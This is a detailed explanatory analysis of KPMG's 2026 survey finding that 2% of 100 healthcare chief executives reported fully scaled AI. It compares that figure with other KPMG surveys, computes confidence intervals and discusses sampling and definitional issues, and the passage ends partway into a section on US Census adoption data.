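# KPMG's finding that 2% of healthcare organisations have scaled AI

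## The KPMG survey and what it reported

For its *Global Healthcare CEO Outlook 2026*, KPMG, a worldwide network of accounting and consulting firms, surveyed 100 chief executives of healthcare organisations. Of these, 2% reported that artificial intelligence (AI) was fully scaled in their organisation, with measurable benefits across its core workflows (the sequences of tasks it cannot run without). The trade publication ICT&health covered this result in *KPMG* (2026), published on 19 November 2026, under the headline that only 2% of healthcare organisations have scaled AI. The healthcare figures for 2026 come from ICT&health's account of KPMG's report, not the report itself.

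The 2% figure counts only organisations at the most advanced stage of AI adoption, not all those that use AI. Most respondents were at earlier stages, including the 52% of chief executives who said they had AI running in several areas and were beginning to see good results.

### KPMG and its yearly survey of chief executives

KPMG's firms audit companies' accounts, handle their tax and sell them advice. KPMG's *2026 CEO Outlook Pulse Survey* (2026) describes a "global organization of independent member firms" with ties to KPMG International Limited, an English company. The United States and China, for example, have separate KPMG firms, and the US firm has its own chief executive. Each firm can publish its own reports alongside the international ones. KPMG has a commercial interest in the subject because its firms sell advice to the kinds of organisation it surveys.

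KPMG surveys the chief executives of large companies every year and publishes the results as its CEO Outlook. The 2025 edition was the eleventh. Board Agenda's *KPMG 2025 Global CEO Outlook* reports that the survey covered 1,350 chief executives from 11 markets and 12 industries, all running companies with more than US$500 million in annual revenue. KPMG collected the responses between 5 August and 10 September 2025, according to Dataconomy's *KPMG CEOs prioritize AI investment in 2025* (2025).

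The 2026 edition was slightly bigger, with 1,400 chief executives in 12 markets. Fieldwork ran from 11 August to 21 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' report on the African results, *African CEOs Put AI High on Investment Agendas, Though Few Say*. KPMG published global results in mid-October and then, as in other years, released separate reports on parts of the sample. The African report covers 176 chief executives, and the Chinese one covers 125, according to a news report by 吴 (2026), *报告称中国CEO对企业发展前景判断更趋积极*. For its American edition, KPMG surveyed 400 heads of large companies. The healthcare report covers an industry instead of a country or region, and includes one in fourteen of the 1,400 respondents.

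Some facts about that slice remain unknown, and they matter for anyone who wants to use the 2% figure:

- **The wording of the question.** ICT&health paraphrases the answers and does not quote the questionnaire.
- **The countries.** The study covered 12 markets, but there is no published breakdown of where the 100 healthcare chief executives work.
- **The minimum revenue.** The US$500 million floor belongs to 2025. KPMG may well have kept it in 2026, but the press accounts of the new edition do not confirm that.

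If the floor did stay the same, the respondents run hospital groups and other large healthcare businesses. A family doctor's practice or a small rural hospital would fall far below it, so "healthcare organisations" in the headline would describe a much broader group than the one sampled.

The missing wording is the most awkward gap, because ICT&health describes the 2% in two ways. Its opening paragraph describes organisations that "fully integrated AI into their core clinical and operational processes". Further down, it describes the same 2% as having fully scaled AI with measurable benefits across core workflows. A hospital that had built AI into all its core processes but never measured the effect would meet only the first description. The second is safer to rely on because it is more detailed and reads more like an answer option from a questionnaire, though other surveys define "scaled"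 differently.

### What AI does in a hospital

Hospitals use AI in clinical work, in administration and in direct contact with patients. A clinical program might mark suspicious spots on a mammogram for a radiologist to check. An administrative program might read the record of a patient's stay and suggest the billing codes that the hospital sends to the insurer. A chat assistant might explain to a patient how to prepare for an operation and offer a new date if the first one does not suit.

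An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor then corrects and signs. Scribes are used in both of the first two kinds of work and come up constantly in this field. In *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*, Garewal (2026) highlights two uses in American hospitals, scribes and billing software.

Nearly all of these tools need to connect to the electronic health record, the software that holds patients' records and through which most clinical work passes. If a scribe cannot write its note into the record, the doctor has to copy and paste it. A scan-reading tool needs to fetch last year's images from the hospital's systems to compare them with the new ones.

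A hospital usually begins with a pilot, which is a limited trial of a tool in one place or with one group, before deciding whether to use it more widely. For example, twelve cardiologists might try an AI scribe for three months. If the hospital then bought the scribe for every clinic, the tool would be in general use, but only for one task, writing notes.

The survey's top answer requires more than that, because it refers to core workflows in the plural. These include admitting, diagnosing and treating patients, and billing for the treatment. A hospital can run for a week without its chat assistant but not without admissions.

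A care pathway is the series of steps a patient goes through, from prevention and diagnosis to treatment, recovery and follow-up. For someone with a worn-out hip, the pathway might run from the family doctor to an X-ray, a surgeon's clinic, the operation, some weeks of physiotherapy and a check-up. One pathway involves many workflows and often several organisations, so a tool that speeds up one step may only get the patient into the next queue sooner.

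### The four answers on AI

ICT&health reports four answers to the question about how far AI had come. They appear here from the least advanced to the most.

| Answer, as ICT&health describes it | Share of the 100 chief executives |
|---|---|
| Experimenting with AI or using it selectively, with limited impact | 41% |
| Deploying AI across multiple areas, with tangible positive results beginning to emerge | 52% |
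| AI integrated into digital and virtual care pathways | 5% |
| Fully scaled implementation, with measurable benefits across core workflows | 2% |

The shares add up to 100, which suggests that each chief executive picked one answer from a list. Unless KPMG weighted the answers, each percentage point is one of the 100 respondents, so the 2% is two chief executives and the 5% is five. Counts that small have a large sampling error.

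The table shows no organisations without AI, either because KPMG did not offer that answer or because none of the hundred chose it. The lowest step includes selective use, so it would cover both a hospital group with one scan-reading tool in one department and a group that had run a dozen pilots and kept none.

The 52% group is the largest and the hardest to picture, because "multiple areas" could mean two or twenty. It would include a hospital that uses AI scribes in its clinics and AI coding software in its billing office, provided its chief executive saw some benefit. It would also include a hospital that uses AI in nearly every department but has only begun to see benefits, though that hospital may be closer to the 2% than to the first hospital.

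The third answer is about where AI is used, in digital and virtual care such as video consultations or home monitoring of patients, whereas the other three are about how widely an organisation uses AI and what it gets out of it. A chief executive whose hospital used AI in its virtual clinic and in several other areas would have had to choose between two true answers. If many were in that position, the 5% understates how common AI is in virtual care. As ICT&health reports it, the third answer also doesn't mention results, so only 54% of the chief executives, the 52% and the 2% together, clearly reported a benefit beyond limited impact.

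All of these are a chief executive's own description of the organisation. The head of a hospital group with thirty sites may have a fair idea of what the group has bought but a much vaguer idea of what the night staff use.

### Investment, returns and hiring

In the other headline answers, 83% of the healthcare chief executives called AI a major investment priority for the next three years, 23% expected a return on that investment within six to twelve months, and 91% expected their workforce to grow over the next three years. ICT&health contrasts the 83% with the 2% and describes ambition as running ahead of results. Beccy Fenton, KPMG International's global head of healthcare, concludes from the gap that hospitals must redesign care itself, not just add applications.

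EconoTimes reports that 79% of the whole sample of 1,400 named AI a top investment priority, compared with 83% in healthcare. The overall share was 64% in 2024 and 71% in 2025, according to Dataconomy. In 2026 a chief executive in almost any industry was likely to call AI a priority, so healthcare's figure mostly reflects a view shared across industries.

Healthcare chief executives expected returns from AI slightly sooner, if anything, than chief executives overall. Of all 1,400 surveyed, 71% expected a return in one to three years and 12% expected it to take longer, so at most 17% expected one in under a year. Among healthcare respondents, 23% expected a return in six to twelve months. With only a hundred healthcare respondents, the difference is too small to rely on, but there is no evidence here that they expected an unusually long wait.

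The share expecting a bigger workforce, 91%, is close to the 89% among chief executives in all industries, which makes it less remarkable than ICT&health suggests in calling it one of the report's most striking findings. The expected growth can also be slight. *KPMG's CEO on why AI safety isn't another Y2K* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in the American edition, 89% expected to add people over three years, but 60% expected to add less than 5%. Of the same American chief executives, 53% were also planning cuts in some areas because of AI. An organisation can shrink its billing office and still grow overall by hiring nurses. Tim Walsh, who heads KPMG in the United States, agreed with the direction of these workforce answers but told Lichtenberg that "you've got to discount the percentages", which is sensible advice for the healthcare figures too.

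In the American edition, only 9% of the 400 chief executives said that current AI models had been transformational in their organisation, according to Marketplace's *America's CEOs are spending big on AI, new KPMG survey finds* (2026). The gap between this figure and the 2% doesn't measure how far healthcare lags, because "transformational" and "fully scaled" are different tests and the 400 come from many industries. But both figures concern whether AI has changed the organisation as a whole, and both are very low even though the respondents were spending heavily on it. Walsh's explanation to Marketplace was that companies first have to clean up their data and rework processes that are often decades old.

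### The 2025 edition

KPMG also ran a healthcare edition in 2025, surveying 110 chief executives. It listed among its main findings that 72% of them said their organisation was keeping pace with AI development. That figure and the 2% reported a year later come from different questions, so the gap between them does not show a collapse in confidence.

Keeping pace means keeping up with something that is itself changing, and each chief executive decides what that is. One might compare the organisation with rival hospitals, another with the tools on the market, and a third with the plan the board approved in spring. The chief executive of a hospital running many pilots could honestly say it was keeping pace and then, without contradiction, choose a 2026 answer that placed it among the 41% or the 52%.

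KPMG also asked its global sample about pace in 2026. Worldwide, 66% of chief executives said their organisation was matching or exceeding the pace of AI advances, compared with 14% of the African respondents. African companies may well be further behind, and 42% of their chief executives expected to wait more than three years for a return on AI, against 12% worldwide. But the 52-point gap is probably partly due to how strictly people judge themselves, and EconoTimes points out that the measure is the executives' own assessment, not a technical audit.

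A fair comparison would need either the 2026 healthcare answer on keeping pace, to set beside the 72%, or a 2025 healthcare answer on scaling, to set beside the 2%. Without one of these, the two editions cannot show whether healthcare organisations made progress with AI between the summer of 2025 and the summer of 2026.

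## What counts as having scaled AI

The chief executives in the 2% reported that their organisations had fully rolled out AI, that it reached their core workflows, and that the benefits there were measurable. An organisation that falls short on any one of these belongs in a lower category.

A group of ten hospitals that uses AI to admit patients, read scans and prepare bills, and has good figures on the results, would not count as having scaled AI if it does this in only six of the ten, because the rollout is incomplete. A hospital that uses AI throughout its personnel, purchasing and marketing departments, also with good figures, would not count because those are not core workflows. A hospital with AI in every core workflow would not count if it doesn't know what difference the AI makes. Going by the answers as ICT&health describes them, all three would probably be among the 52% with AI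 in multiple areas and results beginning to emerge, alongside organisations that have done far less. That answer doesn't fit the hospital without figures well, but the other answers describe it worse.

When a definition requires several conditions at once, few organisations may meet it even if many meet each condition. If 30% of organisations met each of three conditions independently, only 2.7% would meet all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). The real overlap would probably be larger, because an organisation that spends enough to roll AI out fully has good reason to measure the effect. Organisations in the other 98% may still have AI in their core workflows or have measured benefits from it.

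The wording also leaves respondents a fair amount to interpret. A chief executive could honestly call a benefit "measurable" before anyone had measured it. "Fully" might mean every site or nearly every site. Each chief executive also presumably decided which workflows were core.

### Whether the four answers form one scale

On a proper scale, an organisation at one step has also done what the lower steps describe. The 5% answer, about virtual care, does not fit this pattern. A trauma hospital could scale AI through all its core workflows without offering virtual care, and a company that sees patients only by video could integrate AI into its one care pathway and have no other use of AI to report.

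Adding the 5% to the 2% would therefore not show that 7% of healthcare organisations are at an advanced stage. The flaw has a limited effect on the headline figure, though. Even if all five chief executives who chose virtual care had also scaled AI in the full sense, the share would only rise to 7%.

The other three answers pose a different problem because they tie how widely AI is used to how much good it does. No answer fits well for a hospital with one tool that works superbly, or for a hospital that uses AI everywhere but has gained little from it.

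### The 13% in KPMG's technology report

KPMG has also published a higher figure for healthcare. For the healthcare edition of KPMG's *Global tech report 2026* (2026), which came out in May, the firm surveyed 128 technology leaders, such as chief information officers and chief AI officers, at healthcare organisations with more than US$1 billion in annual revenue. They placed their organisations at one of four levels:

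- 13% were putting AI into production at scale, with a return on investment from multiple uses.
- 66% had invested in core business capabilities and had some uses running across the organisation and returning value.
- 17% were running multiple tests and had a few uses in production, but no return yet.
- 4% had a small number of tests and had identified some possible uses.

"Production" here means everyday work rather than a trial, and return on investment is what a project brings in or saves compared with its cost.

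The 13% answer is easier to meet than the 2% answer in two ways. It doesn't require AI in core workflows, so several profitable uses in purchasing, staffing and finance would be enough. KPMG's report describes such back-office work as among the easiest and least risky places to use AI. The 13% answer also doesn't require a complete rollout, since a hospital group can deploy AI "at scale" long before its rollout is complete. It looks stricter on benefits, because a return on investment takes costs into account, while a measurable benefit could be a shorter wait that cost more than it was worth.

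The respondents differ too. A chief information officer probably knows better than a chief executive which systems are in daily use, but may be running the AI programme and so have reason to rate it favourably.

The 13% is also older than its publication date suggests, because KPMG did the research in 2025, according to the all-sector edition of the *Global tech report 2026*. That edition covers 2,500 technology executives. Healthcare and life sciences made up 10% of them, or about 250 people, which fits the 128 in the healthcare edition plus the 124 that KPMG counts in its life sciences edition. The lower figure therefore came about a year after the higher one. Healthcare organisations are very unlikely to have abandoned scaled AI in between, when other measures of adoption were rising. The different question, the different respondents and chance are much more likely explanations for the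 drop.

Of the same technology leaders, 76% expected to be deploying AI at scale within 12 months, the highest share in any sector KPMG surveyed. Only 13% were already doing so, and another 66% were one level below, for a total of 79%. The forecast therefore implies that almost every organisation getting value from AI would be at the top level within a year.

Past results give little reason to expect this. Across all sectors, KPMG found that the share at the top level fell from 31% in the previous survey to 24%, although 68% expected to reach it by the end of 2026. In the same report, KPMG asked whether organisations could realistically make similar leaps in ten kinds of technology in one year. The 2% from autumn 2026 doesn't prove the expectation wrong, because the chief executives were asked a harder question. But the twelve months are nearly up, and no healthcare figure on scaling published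 since then comes close to 76%.

### Healthcare beside other sectors

KPMG asked several sectors the technology report's question, so differences in wording don't affect the comparison. The figure was 13% in healthcare, 24% across all 2,500 respondents and 26% among the 760 leaders surveyed for the financial services edition of the *Global tech report 2026*. On this evidence, large banks and insurers were about twice as likely as large healthcare organisations to say they had AI working at scale.

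Technology companies had a lower share than healthcare, at around 10% of the more than 155 leaders in their own edition of the *Global tech report 2026*. This is odd because all of them had AI projects under way and KPMG describes the sector as ahead of most others in scaling AI. Perhaps people at a software company expect more before they call something "at scale" than people at a hospital do. If so, the sectors apply different thresholds to the same wording, and their figures are less comparable than they look. Thresholds could also have changed over time, and part of the fall from 31% to 24% may come from executives who learned how much work scaling involves and became stricter about their own organisations.

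Healthcare's position also depends on the level being compared. AI was returning at least some value at 79% of healthcare organisations and 71% of technology companies. The figure for all sectors was 74% (KPMG, 2026). Healthcare was therefore slightly above average at this level, but below average at the top level. Many healthcare organisations had some AI uses that returned value, but comparatively few had expanded to many such uses.

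### Scaling, adoption and return in the AI Pulse

KPMG also runs a quarterly survey of senior executives at large organisations. In its *Global AI Pulse Q1 2026* (2026), 2,110 executives in 20 countries and territories placed their organisation in one of six phases. Of these, 54% chose one of the first three phases (research and development, experimentation, and strategic planning), 26% were scaling AI, 13% were driving its adoption, and 8% had an established return on investment.

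The sector edition of the *Global AI Pulse Q1 2026* gives separate figures for healthcare, with fieldwork dated 19 February to 17 March. In healthcare, 22% were scaling AI, 10% were driving adoption and 6% had an established return. These total 38%, the lowest of the eight sectors, against 53% in technology, media and telecoms. But on established return alone, healthcare was level with financial services and ahead of manufacturing (5%), energy (4%) and life sciences (3%).

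The 22% is the share of healthcare organisations that are scaling AI, which is a much weaker claim than having scaled it. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) defines the scaling phase as "early adoption and optimisation with measurable outputs", so a hospital that has barely begun can be in it. Embedding AI across the organisation belongs to the next phase, called driving adoption, and an established return comes last.

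Each organisation can be in only one phase, so the share that is scaling can fall as organisations advance to a later phase. Between the first and second quarters, that share fell from 26% to 22% across all sectors, while the share driving adoption rose from 13% to 22%. Some organisations had presumably moved from scaling to driving adoption.

An established return doesn't imply that AI has spread through the whole organisation, either. In KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q3 2026* (2026), 65% of the organisations with an established return had a formal system for managing AI across the enterprise. The other 35% had no such system, as one might expect if a few departments were producing most of the return. KPMG collected the answers between 23 July and 26 August, partly overlapping with its survey of chief executives.

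The Pulse's closest match to the three conditions behind the 2% is KPMG's category of "AI leaders". These organisations are supposed to combine wide deployment, measurable value and AI that operates across workflows. About 11% of the first-quarter sample qualified, but only 82% of these leaders agreed that AI was currently delivering meaningful business value, so the label is looser than its definition suggests.

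KPMG's *Intelligent healthcare*, a 2025 guide for healthcare organisations, divides progress with AI into three phases but has no threshold for scaled AI. In the first phase, Enable, an organisation writes a strategy and launches pilots. In Embed, it builds AI into its workflows and redesigns jobs around it. In Evolve, it changes its business model and works with partners on problems that affect the whole sector. By this scheme, an organisation in the 2%, which gave the top answer in the chief executive survey, would be well into Embed but need not have started Evolve.

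The table puts the healthcare figures in order, from the strictest result to the loosest. Some rows add up two or more answers.

| Survey and respondents | What the respondents reported | Share in healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| CEO Outlook 2026: 100 chief executives, August to September 2026 | Full rollout, with measurable benefits across core workflows | 2% |
| AI Pulse Q1 2026: senior executives, February to March 2026 | An established return on investment | 6% |
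| Tech report 2026: 128 technology leaders, 2025 | AI in production at scale, with a return from multiple uses | 13% |
| AI Pulse Q1 2026 | Driving adoption, or an established return | 16% |
| AI Pulse Q1 2026 | Scaling, driving adoption, or an established return | 38% |
| CEO Outlook 2026 | Results at least beginning to emerge in multiple areas | 54% |
| AI Pulse Q1 2026 | AI currently delivering meaningful business value | 62% |
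| Tech report 2026 | At least some uses running and returning value | 79% |

### Four organisations that are hard to place

The definitions are easier to judge when applied to particular organisations. The four below are invented, but none is far-fetched.

**Every doctor in a hospital has an AI scribe, and the hospital treats the same number of patients as before.** The rollout is complete but covers only one task, so the 52% answer fits better than the 2% answer. The unchanged number of patients doesn't count against the hospital, because "benefits" could mean minutes saved on each note or fewer doctors finishing their paperwork at home, as long as those effects are measurable. In the technology report, the hospital would miss the top level, which requires several uses of AI. In the Pulse, its chief executive could reasonably say that the hospital was driving adoption, which is two phases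 beyond strategic planning.

**A breast screening service might use AI on every scan, inside a hospital that uses AI nowhere else.** If the service were a separate company, its chief executive could reasonably choose the 2% answer, provided that AI also handled other central tasks such as inviting women for screening. But the service is a department, and the hospital's chief executive answers for the whole hospital. They would have to choose selective use "with limited impact", even if the programme was finding many cancers that radiologists used to miss. The women get the same screening in both cases, so the answers differ only because of where the organisation's boundary is drawn. The technology report has no suitable level for this hospital, because its two lower levels are for AI with no return yet and its two upper levels are for several uses.

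**A hospital group has two hundred wards and forty AI tools, each used in a different ward.** Four wards in five have no tool. No tool has spread beyond one ward, so the group clearly falls short of full rollout, and its chief executive would choose between the 52% and the 41% depending on the results. The group could do best in the technology report. If several of the tools pay for themselves, the group has a return from multiple uses, and its level depends on what its chief information officer understands by "at scale". The officer might choose the top level if it means the number of tools, but not if it means how many patients and staff they reach. Under *Intelligent healthcare*, the group is probably still in Enable, launching pilots.

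**A health insurer has saved a great deal of money with AI, all of it in billing.** KPMG's healthcare practice works with payers as well as hospitals, so an insurer might have been among the respondents, though the published accounts don't show whether one was. Billing is core work for an insurer, and this one has the best-measured benefits of the four. It misses the 2% answer because billing is one workflow and the answer refers to several. In the Pulse, however, it could claim an established return, the most advanced phase. If the savings come from several uses, such as checking codes, spotting duplicate claims and detecting fraud, it might also belong at the top level of the technology report.

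None of the four would clearly be among the 2%, though the screening service would be if it were independent and used AI more broadly. Three of them could appear at or near the top of at least one other KPMG survey. Only the 2% answer depends on AI spreading across several kinds of core work, the condition they find hardest to meet.

### How much of the difference comes from the definition

The effect of the definition is clearest when the same people answer more than one question in one survey. In the first-quarter Pulse, 62% of healthcare executives agreed that AI was delivering meaningful business value, and 6% placed their organisation in the phase of established return. Because the same executives answered both questions at the same time, the whole difference of 56 percentage points comes from what KPMG asked. The second-quarter results for all sectors show the same pattern, with 76%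 reporting meaningful value and 7% an established return.

Two questions in the technology report are more alike, so comparing them better shows how the word "scaled" affects the answers. Of the 2,500 executives in all sectors, 24% said they were deploying AI at scale with a return from multiple uses. When KPMG asked about the maturity of various technologies, only 10% described AI and automation as "fully scaled" in their organisation. The second question grouped AI with automation, but most of the gap probably comes from the difference between "at scale" and "fully scaled".

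Applying the same ratio to healthcare would reduce its 13% to about 5%. This estimate is rough because healthcare leaders may not react to the two phrases as other executives do. It suggests that the word "fully" could account for more than half of the gap between 13% and 2%. The rest could come from the requirement that AI reach core workflows, from asking chief executives instead of technology leaders, or from chance, which matters a good deal when the 2% represents only two people.

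Both groups answered the same question, so its wording can't explain why healthcare trailed financial services by 13% to 26%. The gap reflects either a real difference between the sectors or a difference in how strictly their technology leaders judge themselves.

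## How much two answers out of a hundred can show

The 2% represents two chief executives. The figure would have been 1% if one of them had chosen a different answer, and 4% if two more had chosen the top answer. Another hundred chief executives, recruited in the same way in the same weeks, could have produced either result.

A confidence interval is the range of true values that fits a sample result at a stated level of confidence, if the sample was random. For two answers out of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%.

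### The interval around 2%

The usual textbook formula starts from the standard error, the typical distance between a sample result and the true value. The standard error here is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 100) = 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 2% gives a range from −0.7% to 4.7%. A share can't be negative, so the formula doesn't work here, as tends to happen when the count is close to zero.

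The exact method avoids this by calculating the probability of each possible count. To find the upper limit, suppose the true share were 7%. Each chief executive would then have a 93% chance of giving another answer.

- The chance that none of the 100 gives the top answer is 0.93¹⁰⁰, or 0.07%.
- The chance that exactly one does is 100 × 0.07 × 0.93⁹⁹, or 0.53%.
- The chance that exactly two do is 4,950 × 0.07² × 0.93⁹⁸, or 1.98%, where 4,950 is the number of different pairs among 100 people.

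These add up to 2.6%, so a true share of 7% would rarely produce a result as low as two. A 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so the upper limit is 7.04%, the true share at which the total drops to 2.5%. The lower limit is 0.24%, or about one organisation in 400, because at that share two or more top answers would turn up only 2.5% of the time.

The same calculation gives these intervals for neighbouring results:

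| Chief executives giving the top answer, out of 100 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 3.6% |
| 1 | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| 3 | 0.6% to 8.5% |
| 4 | 1.1% to 9.9% |

All five intervals stay below 10%, so one or two changed answers would not alter the finding that fully scaled AI was rare in this group. But the intervals overlap so much that the survey can't distinguish a true share of 1% from one of 5%. If next year's edition found five such organisations, the reported share would more than double, but chance could easily account for the whole rise.

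The textbook formula for the margin of error works well for figures near 50%, such as the 52% who reported AI in several areas, with results beginning to emerge. It gives a margin of about ten points either way, from 42% to 62%. This interval is wider in percentage points than the one around 2%, but much narrower in proportion to the figure itself. The true figure could be about a fifth higher or lower than 52%, whereas for the 2% it could be three and a half times as high or an eighth as high. Two changed answers would move the 52% only to 50% or 54%.

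### Whether chance explains the gap between 2% and 13%

In KPMG's technology report, 13% of the 128 healthcare technology leaders, or about 17, reported AI at scale. To test whether chance could explain the difference, suppose both surveys measured the same thing and the true share was the same in both groups.

1. The two surveys together have 19 top answers from 228 people, or 8.3%, which is the best estimate of the shared figure.
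2. The standard error of the difference is then √(0.083 × 0.917 × (1/100 + 1/128)) = 0.037, or 3.7 points.
3. The actual difference is 13.3 − 2.0 = 11.3 points, which is about three standard errors.

Chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, only about twice in a thousand comparisons. The result is also fairly robust, since the gap would still be 2.4 standard errors if four chief executives had given the top answer instead of two.

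The stricter wording and chance could together explain the whole gap between 13% and 2%. Adjusting the 13% for the phrase "fully scaled" brought it down to roughly 5%. If 5% were the true share, a sample of 100 would contain two or fewer organisations that had fully scaled AI about 12% of the time.

The size of the organisations probably matters less. KPMG's technology survey for all sectors included companies with revenue as low as US$100 million, but the minimum for healthcare was US$1 billion, twice the 2025 minimum for chief executives. KPMG says about three in four of the healthcare technology leaders worked for organisations that spent at least US$50 million a year on digital technology. Such organisations can afford many AI projects, which makes the 13% answer easier to give, but they also have more sites to reach before a rollout is complete, which makes the 2% answer harder to give.

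The gap is harder to explain because the 2% is the later figure and adoption was rising fast. In the technology report, 66% of healthcare organisations were actively deploying AI, up from 32% a year earlier.

The remaining possible explanation is that the surveys had different respondents. No published survey asked technology leaders and chief executives the same question, so the size of this effect is unknown. Question wording is still the best-supported explanation, given how much answers varied with the question within single surveys.

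### How KPMG finds its respondents

The interval and the comparison both assume random samples, in which every eligible organisation had a known chance of selection. KPMG has not described its samples as random. The methodology note in KPMG's *2025 Healthcare CEO Outlook* (2025) gives the number of respondents, the markets and the fieldwork dates, but not where KPMG got the names or how many chief executives declined.

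The round numbers suggest that KPMG used quotas, recruiting in each country or industry until it had a set number of people. According to KPMG's *Methodology and acknowledgments* (2022), the survey that year included 400 American chief executives, the same number as in the 2026 American edition. A smaller American survey by KPMG (2026) had 100 respondents, as did the healthcare edition. A random sample of all large companies would be unlikely to produce round totals so often.

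Quotas control how many people come from each group, but not which of them agree to take part. A chief executive with a successful AI programme may be more willing to answer questions about it. KPMG may also find it easier to reach its own clients, who could be further ahead with AI than other hospitals or could have hired consultants because they were behind. The confidence interval doesn't account for any resulting bias, and recruiting 1,000 people in the same way would make the interval much narrower without reducing that bias.

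KPMG's survey almost certainly leaves out small providers such as family practices and independent care homes, given the size of the companies it covers. Poorer countries were also scarce in the 2025 edition, which covered Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its healthcare respondents came mostly from organisations in the US, Canada, China, India and the UK. KPMG surveyed African chief executives in 2026, but the published accounts don't show whether any of them ran healthcare organisations.

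Adding the missing providers would not necessarily lower the figure. A care home with paper records is presumably far from scaling AI, but a practice with three doctors could introduce AI for booking, notes and billing within a month, which would cover much of its core work. A group with thirty hospitals might need years to do the same.

The headline in ICT&health leaves out the word "surveyed", which appears in the article's opening paragraph. Without it, the claim is broader than a survey of a hundred large organisations can support. Each organisation counts once, whether it treats fifty thousand people a year or five million, so the figure doesn't mean that 2% of patients are treated where AI is fully scaled.

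### What chief executives know and what they report

Chief executives have reasons to describe their organisation's progress generously, since the board, investors and staff judge them on it. In the 2025 healthcare edition of the survey, 92% agreed that their board was equipped to handle the adoption of advanced technologies like AI. Yet 55% expected the state of their data to be a problem, and KPMG itself concluded that most healthcare organisations were "ill-prepared to make the most of the opportunity".

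Respondents also readily claim progress when the answer options allow it. In a 2026 survey of mid-sized organisations by RSM, another accounting and consulting firm, 84% of healthcare respondents whose organisations used AI said it was partially or fully integrated across operations and processes. The figure leaves out non-users, but the word "partially" must also have raised it, because a hospital with AI in a few departments could honestly choose that answer.

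When an answer is rare, a small tendency to overstate can outweigh a large tendency to understate. Suppose that two of the hundred organisations had scaled AI and the other 98 had not. If 1% of the 98 chief executives chose the top answer out of optimism or by mistake, that would add about one false case. One of the two genuine cases, or half of them, would have to go unreported to cancel it out.

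Editing errors also matter more for small figures. In the 2025 healthcare edition, the share of chief executives confident in the global economy is 65% in the text but 62% in the chart beside it. A three-point error makes little difference to a figure that large, but it would more than double a 2% result.

Chief executives can also miss AI that their staff already use. Garewal cites a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association in which 81% of physicians used AI, and some of them may use tools that their hospital never bought. A chief executive who doesn't know about this use could choose limited or selective use, the answer 41% gave, when the answer 52% gave was closer to the truth. Chief executives are unlikely to miss many cases of scaled AI, because a hospital can hardly complete a rollout across its core workflows without its chief executive noticing.

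Difficulty measuring AI's benefits is a more likely reason for understatement. Condon (2026) reports in *CFOs struggle to prove AI's value* that the consulting firm Deloitte found many health systems lack mature ways to attribute financial results to their AI investments. In KPMG's technology report, 69% of healthcare leaders agreed that traditional performance indicators are not enough to track AI. A careful chief executive without good figures would avoid an answer that mentions measurable benefits, even if AI had reached every core workflow and was helping.

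### KPMG's commercial interest

KPMG sells the kind of work that its healthcare reports recommend. Its first recommendation in the healthcare technology report is to define a "target operating model", a plan for how an organisation's people, processes and systems should fit together. Consultants are paid to write such plans. In the same report, KPMG urges executives to "prioritize much greater investment", describes projects for the American hospital group AdventHealth and the National Health Service in England, and ends with a section on how it can help. In its 2025 chief executive report, KPMG advertises a network of 5,000 healthcare specialists and invites readers to contact their local firm.

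KPMG is open about the connection between its surveys and its sales. Lichtenberg interviewed Tim Walsh, the head of KPMG in the US, about the 2026 American edition, in which 85% of chief executives expected cybercrime and weak cybersecurity to affect their organisation's prosperity. Walsh called the work of securing old computer systems "a multi-billion dollar business opportunity" for the firm. He was talking about cybersecurity, but the 2% figure could also help KPMG sell AI services to healthcare organisations.

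None of this is evidence that KPMG changed the answers or that the figure is too low. A high figure would have been just as useful for selling advice, because hospitals that think their rivals are ahead may hire consultants to catch up. The technology report makes roughly that case, highlighting the fast growth in deployment and the 76% of leaders who expected to be using AI at scale within a year, then concluding that "it is time to lead, not follow". If KPMG recommends transformation whether progress is fast or slow, neither result strongly supports the recommendation.

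KPMG's commercial interest is more likely to affect which questions it asks, where it sets the top answer and what it concludes from the results. Beccy Fenton's conclusion that hospitals must redesign care may be good advice, but the count of two doesn't test it. A test would have to compare hospitals that redesigned care with similar ones that only added AI tools, and the published results include no such comparison.

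## How widely AI is used in healthcare

In the United States, where the evidence is best, about a quarter of healthcare businesses, four in five hospitals and seven in ten doctors use AI. AI plays some part in perhaps a third of visits to medical practices. These figures count any working use of an AI tool, however small. That is a much lower standard than the full rollout with measurable benefits that 2% of chief executives reported to KPMG.

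The figures also differ from one another, mainly because they count different things. Surveys of the whole economy have the same problem. The San Francisco Fed's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* cites one survey of business leaders implying that 78% of the labour force works at firms that have adopted AI. In another, about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI (which produces text or images) for work. The Fed thinks the biggest cause of such differences is probably whom each survey samples and what unit it counts.

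### Ten imaginary hospitals

Suppose ten separately owned hospitals each have 200 doctors and one AI tool, a scribe used in a single clinic. In each hospital, 20 doctors use the scribe in half of their consultations. If all doctors have the same number of consultations, the scribe drafts the note in 5% of all consultations.

Then nine of the hospitals cancel their contracts, and the tenth gives the scribe to all its doctors, who use it every time.

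| What a survey might count | One clinic in every hospital | Every clinic in one hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that use AI | 10 of 10 (100%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Doctors who use AI | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | 200 of 2,000 (10%) |
| Consultations with AI's help | 50,000 of 1,000,000 (5%) | 100,000 of 1,000,000 (10%) |

A survey of hospitals would show a sharp fall in AI use, even though AI now helps with twice as many consultations. A survey of doctors would show no change. A survey of businesses would show the same fall as the survey of hospitals, but only because each hospital has a different owner. If one company owned all ten hospitals, it would count as a single user of AI before and after the change.

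None of the hospitals has scaled AI in either column. Even the tenth uses it for only one task.

### Healthcare businesses

The US Census Bureau asks American employers every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Until November 2025, the question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. It now covers any business function, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Figures from before and after the change are not comparable.

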